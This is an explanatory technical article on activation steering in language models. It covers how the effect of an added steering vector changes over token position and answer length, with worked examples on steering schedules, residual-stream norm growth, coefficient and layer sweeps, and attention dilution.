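# How the effect of activation steering changes over token position and generation length

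## What activation steering does and what it means for its effect to decay

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Someone who wants more polite answers or firmer refusals, for example, adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a model the prompt "I hate you because" and added a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate". The model responded with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

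How long such a change lasts is less clear. Some researchers edit the activations at a single token and find an effect far into the answer, while others repeat the edit at every token and still see the behaviour weaken. Comparing these findings requires knowing where the edit is made, how it can affect later tokens, and what each study measured.

### Tokens, layers and the key-value cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that appears in several of the experiments, has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this stream in two steps, which for position i are:

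h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

next hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part that carries information between positions, and it carries it in one direction: position i draws on positions 1 to i and never on later ones. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head computes a query from the vector at position i, and a key and a value from the vector at every available position j. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that position gets, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

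output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · valueⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

d is the number of entries in the key vector, and the weights sum to one. Below, "position 6 reads position 4" means that the heads at position 6 use the key and value of position 4 in this way.

Generation has two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer in the key-value cache. The final vector at the last prompt position gives a probability for each possible next token, and the model picks one. In decoding, that token becomes the input at the next position, where the model reads the cache, adds the new keys and values to it, and computes probabilities for the token after that. The model therefore chooses each token at the position just before the token's own. Because the model does not recompute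 stored keys and values, an edit that has entered the cache stays there until generation ends.

### The steering rule

The basic rule is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. Researchers usually obtain v as a difference of means. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, record the residual stream at the same layer and token position each time, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, also built vectors from the main axis of variation among such differences, and from the weights of a linear classifier that separates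 the two groups. The rule for adding v is the same in each case.

The value of α means little by itself, because the same vector changes a short residual stream proportionally more than a long one, and the stream tends to lengthen with depth. Relative strength, the length of αv divided by the length of h, is easier to compare. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, builds it into the rule by adding α‖h‖N, where N has length one, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as h. Even a constant relative strength does not guarantee a constant effect. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

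After the edit, the altered stream passes through the remaining layers at that position. Those layers compute altered keys and values, which go into the cache and which the model uses at later positions. The keys and values in layers before the edit are unchanged. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) calls the spread through the layers vertical and the spread to later tokens horizontal. Decay over token position concerns the horizontal spread.

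### Steering schedules

A schedule determines which positions receive the vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) represents the vector added at position t as mₜαv, where the gate mₜ is 1 if the position gets the edit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prompt is "Describe the sea:", with the colon as its fourth token, and the model answers "Waves roll in". The prompt fills positions 1 to 4 and the answer fills positions 5 to 7. The model generates "Waves" from its output at position 4, "roll" from its output at position 5 and "in" from its output at position 6. Its output at position 7 gives the probabilities for the next token.

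| Schedule | Positions edited directly | Later positions that only read edited ones | First generated token that the edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only, all prompt tokens | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | "Waves" |
| Prompt-only, last prompt token | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | "Waves" |
| Prefix Steering over two tokens | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | "Waves" |
| Response-only | 5, 6, 7 | none | "roll" |
| All-position | 1 to 7 | none | "Waves" |
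| One-off cache edit | stored keys and values of 4 | 5, 6, 7 | "roll" |

Prompt-only steering affects the answer only indirectly. Positions 5, 6 and 7 read altered keys and values, and the words they receive as input may already differ. If only the last prompt token gets the vector, positions 1 to 3 keep their ordinary values because they cannot read forwards, so only one of the six positions before position 7 is edited. In a long answer, later positions divide their attention between that one position and hundreds of others. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies Prefix Steering, which starts at the last prompt token, continues for a short span and then stops. With a span of one, it is the same as steering the last prompt token alone.

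Response-only steering adds the vector to the activations of response tokens but not prompt tokens, so the prompt remains unsteered context. If the prompt occupies positions 1 to 4, position 7 receives the vector directly and attends to steered states at positions 5 and 6 and unsteered states at positions 1 to 4. Under all-position steering, every state that position 7 attends to is steered, including its own.

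The table also shows that strict response-only steering cannot change the first word of the answer, because the model chooses it at position 4, before the first edit. Steering "during generation" can also include that position. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2025) adds the vector at the final input position at every generation step. At the first step, that is the last prompt token, so the schedule covers positions 4 to 7. Including position 4 matters because an opening word such as "Sorry" can determine the rest of a reply.

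A one-off cache edit changes stored keys and values instead of applying h′ = h + αv. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt normally, then add one vector to the stored keys and another to the stored values of a single position in every layer. They add nothing during decoding. On its own, this edit would also come too late to affect "Waves", so they append a neutral token, such as a newline, to the prompt. The first word then comes from a position that reads the edited entry.

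Other schedules steer intermittently. Vitenko steers only at paragraph breaks in a chain of reasoning, and *A Coin Flip Per Token* decides at random whether to steer at each token. The strength at which outputs break down also varies greatly between schedules. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient that corrupted most outputs and found it was more than ten times higher when steering only the last prompt token than when steering all positions. Comparing two schedules at the same α therefore means comparing a weak intervention with a strong one.

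### Three things that can fade

Let B(t) be some measure of the behaviour at token position t, for instance the share of answers that are polite at that point. The effect of steering at t is

D(t) = B_steered(t) − B_unsteered(t)

and decay is a shrinking of D(t) towards zero as t grows. In a conversation, t can count turns instead of tokens. The definition leaves out two other things that sometimes go by similar names. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes "decaying steering", in which the experimenter lowers α on purpose as the answer goes on. That is a schedule, and its effect may or may not decay. Collapse, the breakdown of steered text into repetition, early stopping or incoherence, is also separate, although it can pass for decay when broken text no longer shows the behaviour.

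Researchers measure D(t) at three levels.

The trace of a steering edit at position t is the difference between the model's residual streams there when it processes the same text with and without the edit. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters replaced the activation at one token and looked for the change at the next step. Their measurement covered four tokens, including the edited one, so some of the apparent persistence was the edit itself. A trace can also be just the added vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the experimenters added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network.

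**The effect on next-token probabilities for a fixed text.** This is same-text replay. The experimenter feeds a finished text to the model twice, once with the edit and once without, and compares the probabilities at each position. Because the words are identical in both runs, they cannot carry any of the difference. Vitenko takes the ratio of the two probabilities of the token that actually stands in the text, and keeps tokens directly after an edit apart from those that the edit can reach only through the cache. Another measure takes in the whole distribution over possible next tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token:

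KLₜ = Σ_y p_steered(y | earlier text) · log [p_steered(y | earlier text) / p_unsteered(y | earlier text)]

The divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token distributions is zero where they agree and grows as they differ more. Both this divergence and the ratio of steered to unsteered probability for each word depend on the text used to measure them. If the steered model wrote the text, the ratios will tend to be above one because the edit favoured the words it contains.

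The effect on behaviour can be measured in free generation, where each model writes its own answer and a judge or a word count scores it position by position. This captures what a user notices, but it mixes the direct effect of steering with the effect of the earlier text, which differs between the steered and unsteered models after their first differing word.

The effect of steering can differ between these levels. Suppose someone steers the last token of an English prompt towards French, and nine in ten answers come out in French. The replay then uses one of those French answers as its fixed text.

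| Token position in the answer | 2 | 20 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, relative to the length of the residual stream | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the French word in the fixed text, with / without the edit | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Share of answers in French, steered / unsteered | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |

By token 200 the trace has almost disappeared, and the replay shows no difference because the preceding 199 French words make the next French word nearly certain with or without the edit. The behaviour, however, has not faded at all. Someone measuring the effect would therefore report complete decay if they used only the replay, but no decay if they only checked the language of the output.

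A behaviour can also disappear while the edit's effect on probabilities stays constant. Suppose an edit at every position raises the probability of a cheerful word from 0.30 to 0.45 wherever such a word would fit, and the model always picks the most probable token. Early in the answer, the most probable alternative has a probability of 0.40, so the model picks the cheerful word because of the edit. Later, the most probable alternative has a probability of 0.50, so the model picks that instead, even though the edit still raises the cheerful word's probability by 0.15.

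### Controls that a claim of decay needs

The unsteered model's behaviour may also change with position, so a falling curve for the steered model does not establish decay without a baseline from the same positions. Vitenko, whose vector suppresses paragraphs that open with doubt ("Wait", "Hmm"), found such openings in 16% of the first five paragraphs of unsteered answers and in 47% of the 31st to 50th. Whether the effect appears to change also depends on the scale. Steering removed nearly all of these openings throughout, so its effect was constant as a share of the baseline, while the plain difference D(t) roughly tripled. A study should report both the steered and unsteered curves so that readers can calculate either measure.

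The baseline should also use the same software and method of choosing tokens as the steered runs. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) always chose the most probable token, so any difference between outputs came from α. It also included a run at α = 0, which exposed drift between the steered model and the installation that had generated the original responses. When a model samples tokens at random, the experimenter needs several answers per prompt to average out the random variation.

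In conversations, the content of the requests may change with the turn number. A request for code in turn 9 may give the model less opportunity to show the behaviour than a request for a poem in turn 2. *DIAL* (2026) checks this directly by comparing late turns with the same requests asked alone.

Adding a large vector disturbs the model whatever the vector's direction. To separate the effect of v's direction from that of its length, the experimenter also adds a random vector of equal length at the same layer and positions, and plots its effect over t. If both curves have the same shape, the change over position comes from the disturbance. A single random vector is weak evidence, because the effect can vary between random vectors. Vitenko tried three on one set of easy mathematics questions, and their effect on average answer length ranged from no change to a 19% increase. The experimenter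 should also count broken outputs separately. Klerings and colleagues mark an answer as degenerate if it lacks a verb or repeats itself heavily, and exclude these answers from their count of successes.

The last control accounts for answers that have already ended, since only answers that reach token 500 contribute to a measurement at token 500. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 60 easy ones get short answers in which steering shifts the behaviour by a constant 80 percentage points, and 40 hard ones get long answers in which it shifts the behaviour by a constant 20 points. Early on, the average effect is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 points. After the short answers end, the average drops to 20 points, even though the effect didn't fade in any answer.

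Steering can itself cause this selection. Vitenko's vector shortened answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 46% on average, so late paragraphs in the steered group come from the answers that still ran long. An experimenter can report how many answers remain at each position, and can limit the comparison of steered and unsteered answers to the same question to the positions both reach. Same-text replay avoids the mismatch because both runs have the same length, but it measures the effect on probabilities and cannot show what the model would have written.

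## Residual-stream norm, layer choice and steering coefficient

Because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, a steering vector of fixed norm is weaker relative to the stream at late layers than at early ones. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, use this growth to explain why large coefficients do more damage at early layers. Norm growth across layers can weaken steering at every token, but it doesn't explain why the effect would fade between the fifth token and the five-hundredth.

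### How the norm grows with depth

Let rᵢ be the residual stream at one token position before layer i, and f(rᵢ) everything that the layer adds to it through attention and the MLP. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, start from the update rule

rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ + f(rᵢ)

and expand the squared length:

‖rᵢ₊₁‖² = ‖rᵢ‖² + 2⟨rᵢ, f(rᵢ)⟩ + ‖f(rᵢ)‖²

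The middle term is twice the dot product of the stream and the update. It is positive if the update points partly along the stream, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the update points partly against the stream. With ρ for the length of the update divided by the length of the stream, and θ for the angle between them, this becomes

‖rᵢ₊₁‖ = ‖rᵢ‖ · √(1 + 2ρ cos θ + ρ²)

If an update is ρ times as long as the stream, adding it multiplies the norm by 1 + ρ when the two point in the same direction and by √(1 + ρ²) when they are perpendicular. (Liu and colleagues give the square-root formula for updates "aligned" with the stream, but it holds for perpendicular ones.) The norm shrinks only if the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ < −ρ/2, which for ρ = 0.4 means an angle of more than about 102 degrees. Some growth is expected, because two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries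 are almost always close to perpendicular.

The residual-stream norm can grow exponentially with depth only if later layers add longer updates. Suppose the stream starts with a norm of 50 and each layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The squared norm rises by 100 per layer, so after 16 layers the norm is only 64. If each update is instead 40% as long as the current stream, still at right angles, the norm grows by 7.7% per layer and reaches about 164.

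They do not do so automatically, because the model normalises the stream before each attention and MLP step. A common form of this is RMSNorm:

Norm(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ

Here d is the number of entries in h, γ is a learned list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling the norm of h leaves the result unchanged, so a larger residual-stream norm does not by itself produce a larger update. Larger updates have to come from the weights of later layers, some of which do increase exponentially with layer number in GPT2-XL. The residual-stream norm in that model grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, or about eightfold over its 48 layers. One proposed explanation is that a layer can hardly cancel what earlier layers wrote, but can easily overshadow it by writing something slightly larger.

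Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured the growth in three other models. The last column below follows from their per-layer factors and the square-root formula.

| Model | Growth factor per layer | Growth factor across the layers analysed | Length of update relative to stream, if at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 4.3 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 1.5 | 40% |
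| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 4.4 | 87% |

Dhor and Chen fitted a linear approximation to the step from one layer to the next, and it gave growth factors within 3% of the measured ones. But the per-layer factors don't reliably predict the norm at a particular layer. Over all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, a factor of 1.111 compounds to about 3.5, which is less than the 4.3 they found across the layers they analysed. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a factor of 1.326 would produce the measured growth of 4.4 in just over five layers, and growth of more than 25,000 over all 36. Either the growth is uneven or the two columns rest on different averages, so anyone who wants to know the relative strength of a steering vector has to measure the norm at the layer where they add it.

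Liu and colleagues also report exponential growth, but their evidence is weaker. Their numerical example includes a norm for layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, and the figure they cite plots how far prompts lie from their common centre.

### What later layers do with the added vector

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, follow a steering vector from the layer where it enters to the output. Let F be the update that one layer makes. If the experimenter steers at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, then

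h(ℓ, α) = h(ℓ) + αv

h(k+1, α) = h(k, α) + F(h(k, α)), for k = ℓ, …, L−1

Substituting each line into the next gives the stream after the last layer:

h(L, α) = h(ℓ) + αv + R(α)

R(α) is the sum of all the updates from layer ℓ onwards. The added vector αv stays in the residual stream because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it. A later layer can remove αv only by adding −αv.

R(α) is more than the effect of steering, since the layers also write their ordinary updates when α is zero. Subtracting the unsteered run isolates the effect:

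h(L, α) − h(L, 0) = αv + [R(α) − R(0)]

The difference between steered and unsteered activations consists of the vector and the later layers' response to it. The response can reinforce the vector, cancel part of it, or turn it into changes in other directions. The response may need many layers to build up, which would explain why the steering effect in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* survived subtraction of the vector only when the subtraction came at a late layer.

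In these equations, h has one row per token, and attention inside F lets each row use information from earlier rows. The term αv is added only to the rows being steered. In a same-text replay of prompt-only steering, any difference at a generated token therefore comes entirely from the edited positions earlier in the sequence. All-position steering adds αv at full magnitude to every token, so if the effect still fades, the cause must lie in the residual stream the vector is added to, the later layers' response, or the text itself.

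The model turns the final stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

scores = Norm(h(ℓ) + αv + R(α)) · Wᵀ

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If w is the row for a particular token, the added vector contributes directly to that token's score by

√d · α (v ⊙ γ) · w / ‖h(L, α)‖

The final normalisation thus divides the vector's contribution by the norm of the whole stream, including what later layers add, so a given αv has less effect when those layers add more.

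Normalisation also limits what a very large coefficient can achieve. Because every layer normalises its input, R(α) stays bounded as α grows, and αv eventually outweighs everything else. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if every position receives the vector, the scores approach Norm(v) · Wᵀ as α grows, whatever the prompt. The effect would then be the same at every position, but the output would be useless.

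The same reasoning applies to the key-value cache. A layer computes keys and values from the normalised stream, so at a steered position they approach fixed vectors as αv dominates the stream. Raising α can therefore strengthen a steered prompt token's effect on later tokens only up to a limit.

### Relative strength at an early and a late layer

Suppose a model has 26 layers and its residual stream has a norm of 50 at layer 4. The norm grows by 8% per layer, close to the factor for Gemma-2-2B, so it reaches 171 at layer 20 and 272 at the end. The table compares adding a vector at layer 4 with adding it at layer 20. Both cases assume that the vector is at right angles to the stream, and the vector's share of the final norm is calculated without the later layers' response to it.

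| | Added at layer 4 | Added at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the stream at that layer | 50 | 171 |
| Relative strength of a vector of length 10 | 20% | 5.8% |
| Angle by which it turns the stream | 11.3° | 3.3° |
| Its length as a share of the final norm | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Length needed for a relative strength of 20% | 10 | 34 |
| That length as a share of the final norm | 3.7% | 12.6% |

With equal norms, the two vectors make the same direct contribution to the output. But the vector at layer 4 turns the residual stream by 11 degrees, and 22 layers then process the change, while the vector at layer 20 turns it by 3 degrees, and six layers follow. This is why a coefficient that is harmless at a late layer can disrupt the model at an early one.

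The two interventions still differ when their relative strengths are matched. The late vector must then be 3.4 times as long as the early one, and its direct contribution to the output is 3.4 times as large. It works more by changing the token scores directly and less by changing the computation that produces them. It also changes the stored keys and values in only the last few layers, which limits how much it can affect later tokens through attention.

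Layers differ in how they transform their input as well as in norm. Dhor and Chen predicted each layer's output from its input, using either a separate linear map for each layer or a single map for all of them. Using the single map raised the relative error from 0.263 to 0.433 in GPT-2 small, from 0.326 to 0.417 in Gemma-2-2B, and from 0.244 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Rescaling a vector for the norm at a new layer therefore does not ensure that it will have the same effect on later layers as it had from the original layer.

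### How the norm could cause fading

For a vector added at token position t, with hₜ as the stream at the steered layer, the relative strength is

s(t) = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖hₜ‖

If α and v are fixed, the relative strength s(t) can fall only if ‖hₜ‖ rises. The norm's growth with depth is no reason to expect it to rise with token position, because each generated token enters at the bottom of the network as a new vector and passes through the same layers. At layer 20, the residual stream of token 500 has had as many updates as that of token 5. For s(t) to halve during an answer, the norm at the steered layer would have to double between the early and late tokens.

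The residual-stream norm could in principle change over the course of an answer, because the updates depend on the text. The measurements of growth with depth don't show whether it does, because Dhor and Chen compare layers, and Liu and colleagues use the final token of each prompt. An experimenter can check by recording ‖hₜ‖ at the steered layer throughout the answer, or can scale the added vector to the norm at each position, as Vitenko's rule does. With this scaling, the relative strength cannot change with t, so any remaining decay must have another cause.

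The first token is a known exception. In many models, its residual-stream norm in the middle layers is far larger than that of any other token, which makes the average norm a poor basis for setting the coefficient. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, the first with a norm of 10,000 and the others with a norm of 100. The average is 1,090, so a steering vector scaled to 20% of the average has a norm of 218. That is about 2% of the first token's norm but more than twice the norm of every other token. This affects the relative strength of prompt steering at each position, but it cannot explain a gradual decline in the steering effect, because the jump in norm occurs once, before the answer begins.

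Cho and colleagues tested norm scaling at each token, although in an unusual form of steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a residual-stream vector down into a small number of learned directions called features. At each generation step, a trained controller chose one feature, and they added its direction to the stream. With a fixed coefficient, Gemma 2 2B solved 55.65% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 54.62% without steering. When they scaled the coefficient to the norm at each token, it solved only 41.39%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, norm scaling lowered the score from 49.75% to 45.00%.

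They attributed the losses to training, because the controller had learned which features to choose with a fixed coefficient. Two other ways of varying the coefficient also did badly, which fits this explanation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about norm scaling for an ordinary steering vector. The loss was larger on GSM8K, where answers could run to 1,024 tokens, than on HarmBench, where the limit was 32, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that this is not evidence of an effect of length.

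### Why a constant push can have an uneven effect

The effect of steering can vary over an answer even if the relative strength does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show how in a much simplified model, which assigns a vector to each possible earlier text and computes the token scores directly from it, without layers or attention. Adding a difference-of-means vector changes the probability of token z after text c to

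p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · e^{αM(z)} / Σ_y p(y | c) · e^{αM(y)}

where the sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary. M(z) measures how strongly token z goes with the concept. It is the average log-probability of z after the texts used as positive examples, minus the average after the negative examples. M(z) does not depend on c, so steering multiplies the odds between two given tokens by the same factor after every text.

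The resulting change in probability depends on c. Suppose only two tokens are possible and steering multiplies the odds of the one that fits the concept by six.

| Probability without steering | Probability with steering | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | +42 |
| 2% | 11% | +9 |
| 95% | 99% | +4 |

If an answer moves from a passage where a cheerful word has a 30% chance to one where it has a 2% chance, the measured effect drops from 42 points to 9, even though the push still multiplies the word's odds by the same factor. This drop in baseline probability is a possible cause of fading under all-position steering, separate from norm growth. We cannot tell from a model without attention how much of the fading in a real model it causes.

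### Sweeps over coefficients

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions by varying α in eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. They computed each difference-of-means vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not, averaging the residual stream over all tokens in each text. They then added the vector at every position of the input.

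The simplified model predicts that most tokens related to the concept first gain probability and then lose it as α increases. The slope for token z is

dp_α(z | c)/dα = p_α(z | c) · (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over the steered distribution. M̄ rises with α, so a token starts to lose probability once M̄ passes its own M(z). Eventually the few tokens with the highest M crowd out the rest. The researchers saw this pattern in real models, both when they steered every input position and when they steered only the last one. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens under steering towards joy included "happiness" and "laughter". When they first shortened the vectors to length one, they ran the sweep up to α = 2,000, which illustrates how little a coefficient means without the length of its vector. Steering at early layers more often promoted tokens that had nothing to do with the concept.

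These curves describe a single next token. For longer output, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. The share of positive judgements mostly followed the predicted S-shape, with exceptions especially at early layers. At some coefficients, punctuation became the most probable token and the text degenerated. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise.

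This measure does not capture persistence. The judge was told to accept any single word linked to the concept, so a completion with one joyful word at the start and neutral text afterwards would count the same as one that was joyful throughout. A graded score averaged over the answer would have a similar weakness. A coefficient that produced the behaviour in 60% of sentences from start to finish would get the same average as one whose rate fell steadily from 90% to 30%.

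Stronger steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers measured this as the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, on a million tokens of web text. Their theory predicts a rise proportional to α² near zero, so doubling a small coefficient should roughly quadruple the rise. The measured curves had this U-shape around zero and flattened at large coefficients, where the output no longer depended on the prompt. The researchers suggest finding the largest coefficient before the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the one below it that best brings out the concept within a set limit on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is also averaged over positions, so damage concentrated late in a text could give the same figure as damage spread evenly, and a coefficient chosen this way could still be a poor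 choice for long answers.

### Sweeps over layers

Cho and colleagues varied both the layer and the coefficient. They report that large coefficients hurt performance at early layers and that later layers generally worked better, though the layers they used for their main results include many exceptions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BBQ tests for social bias using questions whose context may or may not settle the answer.

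| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B: layer used | Accuracy without → with steering | Llama 3.1 8B: layer used | Accuracy without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24 | 52.1% → 55.4% | 20 | 61.4% → 62.3% |
| BBQ, answer left open | 5 | 60.2% → 65.9% | 7 | 84.0% → 85.0% |
| BBQ, answer settled | 5 | 84.4% → 84.9% | 30 | 90.1% → 90.2% |
| HarmBench | 21 | 41.5% → 49.1% | 5 | 0.7% → 6.1% |

For HarmBench, the layer used was late in one model and early in the other, even though norms grow with depth in both. This suggests that norm growth is not the main influence on layer choice.

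Several of these gains are also hard to attribute to the chosen features. On MMLU, restricting Gemma to the four answer letters raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and steering reached 55.55% in the same comparison. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing the answer format, and the best layer changed when Cho and colleagues imposed the restriction. On HarmBench, adding randomly chosen features produced about half of the full gain, raising the score to 45.35%. The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. A layer sweep may therefore partly measure the model's reaction to any disturbance of that size.

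The layer sweeps do not measure persistence either. In the MMLU and BBQ tests, the model generated a single token, so the steering effect could not fade. On GSM8K, Cho and colleagues scored only whether the final number was right. The only quantity they plotted over the course of the longer answers was a second trained network's running estimate of whether the answer would succeed. On HarmBench, this estimate separated successful from unsuccessful answers throughout generation, but it cannot show decay because the comparison is not between steered and unsteered answers.

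## How attention passes on or dilutes a steered position

The effect of a steered prompt on later tokens through attention depends on how much those tokens attend to the steered positions. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share on those positions would fall steadily as the answer grew. Real attention is far from even, so its effect on how long steering lasts is harder to predict.

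### The attention share

Suppose the experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at a set S of earlier positions. Let W_K and W_V be the matrices that turn the stream into a head's keys and values, and leave normalisation aside for now. Every value in S then shifts by W_V αv, the steering vector as projected into that head. Since the head outputs a weighted average of values, its new output is

new output = Σⱼ w′ⱼ · valueⱼ + w′_S · W_V αv

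where valueⱼ is the old value at position j, w′ⱼ is the new weight on it, and w′_S is the sum of the new weights on S. This sum is the attention share of the steered positions. Zhu and Zhu derive the same split for one steered token.

The weights change because the edit also moves the keys. For a later position with query q, it changes the score of every steered position by

c = q · W_K αv / √d

and so multiplies their weights, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, by eᶜ. If the steered positions had a share of w_S before the edit, they now have

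w′_S = w_S · eᶜ / (1 − w_S + w_S · eᶜ)

If the steered positions receive 10% of the attention, their share rises to 23% when c = 1 and falls to 4% when c = −1. The same vector can therefore increase or decrease attention to the steered positions, depending on the query.

An attention head with single-number values might give 90% of its attention to a position with value 1 and 10% to a position with value 3, for an output of 1.2. Steering the second position adds 5 to its value. If the attention weights stayed the same, the output would rise by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If steering also raises that position's attention score before softmax by c = 1, the output rises by 1.42, of which 1.16 comes from the added value and 0.26 from attention shifting from the value of 1 to the original value of 3.

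When every position is steered, w_S is 1 for any value of c. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) proves the general result that adding one vector to all keys leaves the attention weights unchanged, and adding one vector to all values adds that vector in full to the head's output. The proof leaves out positional encoding. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so adding the same vector to every key changes the scores by different amounts at different distances, and the changes no longer cancel exactly.

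Steering all positions can still change the attention weights because it also changes the query at the attending position. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering applied to queries alone, which leaves attention unchanged only if it shifts the scores of all keys equally. In the paper's tests, this steering often moved attention away from the tokens the model relied on, and more so at higher strengths. For refusal, with all positions steered, the values matter more than the weights. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that holding the attention weights at their unsteered levels cut the effect by 9% on average, compared with 64% for holding the values.

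### Dilution under uniform attention

If a head attends equally to all visible positions, the attention share is the fraction of those positions that are steered. The table shows this share for a 100-token prompt.

| Schedule | Share after 100 generated tokens | Share after 900 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only, all prompt tokens | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Prompt-only, last prompt token | 1/200 | 1/1000 |
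| Prefix Steering over five tokens | 1/40 | 1/200 |
| Response-only | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| All-position | 1 | 1 |

With a prompt of P tokens and t unsteered generated tokens, the steered tokens' share of attention is P/(P + t) of what it was at the end of the prompt. Steering fewer prompt tokens, even only the last one, lowers the starting share but doesn't change this fraction. The share declines more slowly after a longer prompt. After 900 generated tokens, a fully steered 1,000-token prompt still has a 53% share.

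The share of steered tokens in the context rises during generation under response-only steering, and stays at 100% under all-position steering. Dilution therefore cannot explain why a behaviour weakens under either method.

### How real attention departs from this

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, this token receives almost 80% of the attention (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025). Even a 50% share in a 160-token text would be about 80 times what the token would get if attention were split evenly (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). One common explanation, described in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention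 has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Attention to the first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) approximates this vector as zero and treats the sink as a switch that turns down the head's output.

An attention sink reduces what a steered token can pass on. If the first token takes 80% of the attention and the other positions divide the rest equally, the last prompt token has a share of about 1/5000 after 900 generated tokens, compared with 1/1000 without the sink. Steering the first token as well may help little, because its residual stream often has such a large norm that an ordinary steering vector barely changes its key and value. But a sink that takes a constant share of attention lowers the effect by the same factor at every length, so it doesn't cause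 decay.

Barbero and colleagues tested how an attention sink limits the spread of a change. They replaced one word in a text, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracked the difference through Gemma 7B. The change affected other positions much more when they removed the special token at the start of the text. Swapping a word differs from adding a steering vector, but both affect later positions through attention.

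Attention to the remaining tokens is uneven too. Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens accounted for 80% of a head's attention. This set stayed small as the context grew from about 100 to 360 tokens. A steered token in this set can keep a substantial share of the attention for much longer than it would if attention were spread evenly, while a steered token outside the set may have almost no influence from the start.

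Even a token with a high attention weight loses some of its share of attention as more tokens enter the context. If a steered token has 100 times the unnormalised weight of every other token, its share is 33% with 200 tokens in context and 9% with 1,000. The share would fall more slowly if newer tokens matched the query less well than older ones.

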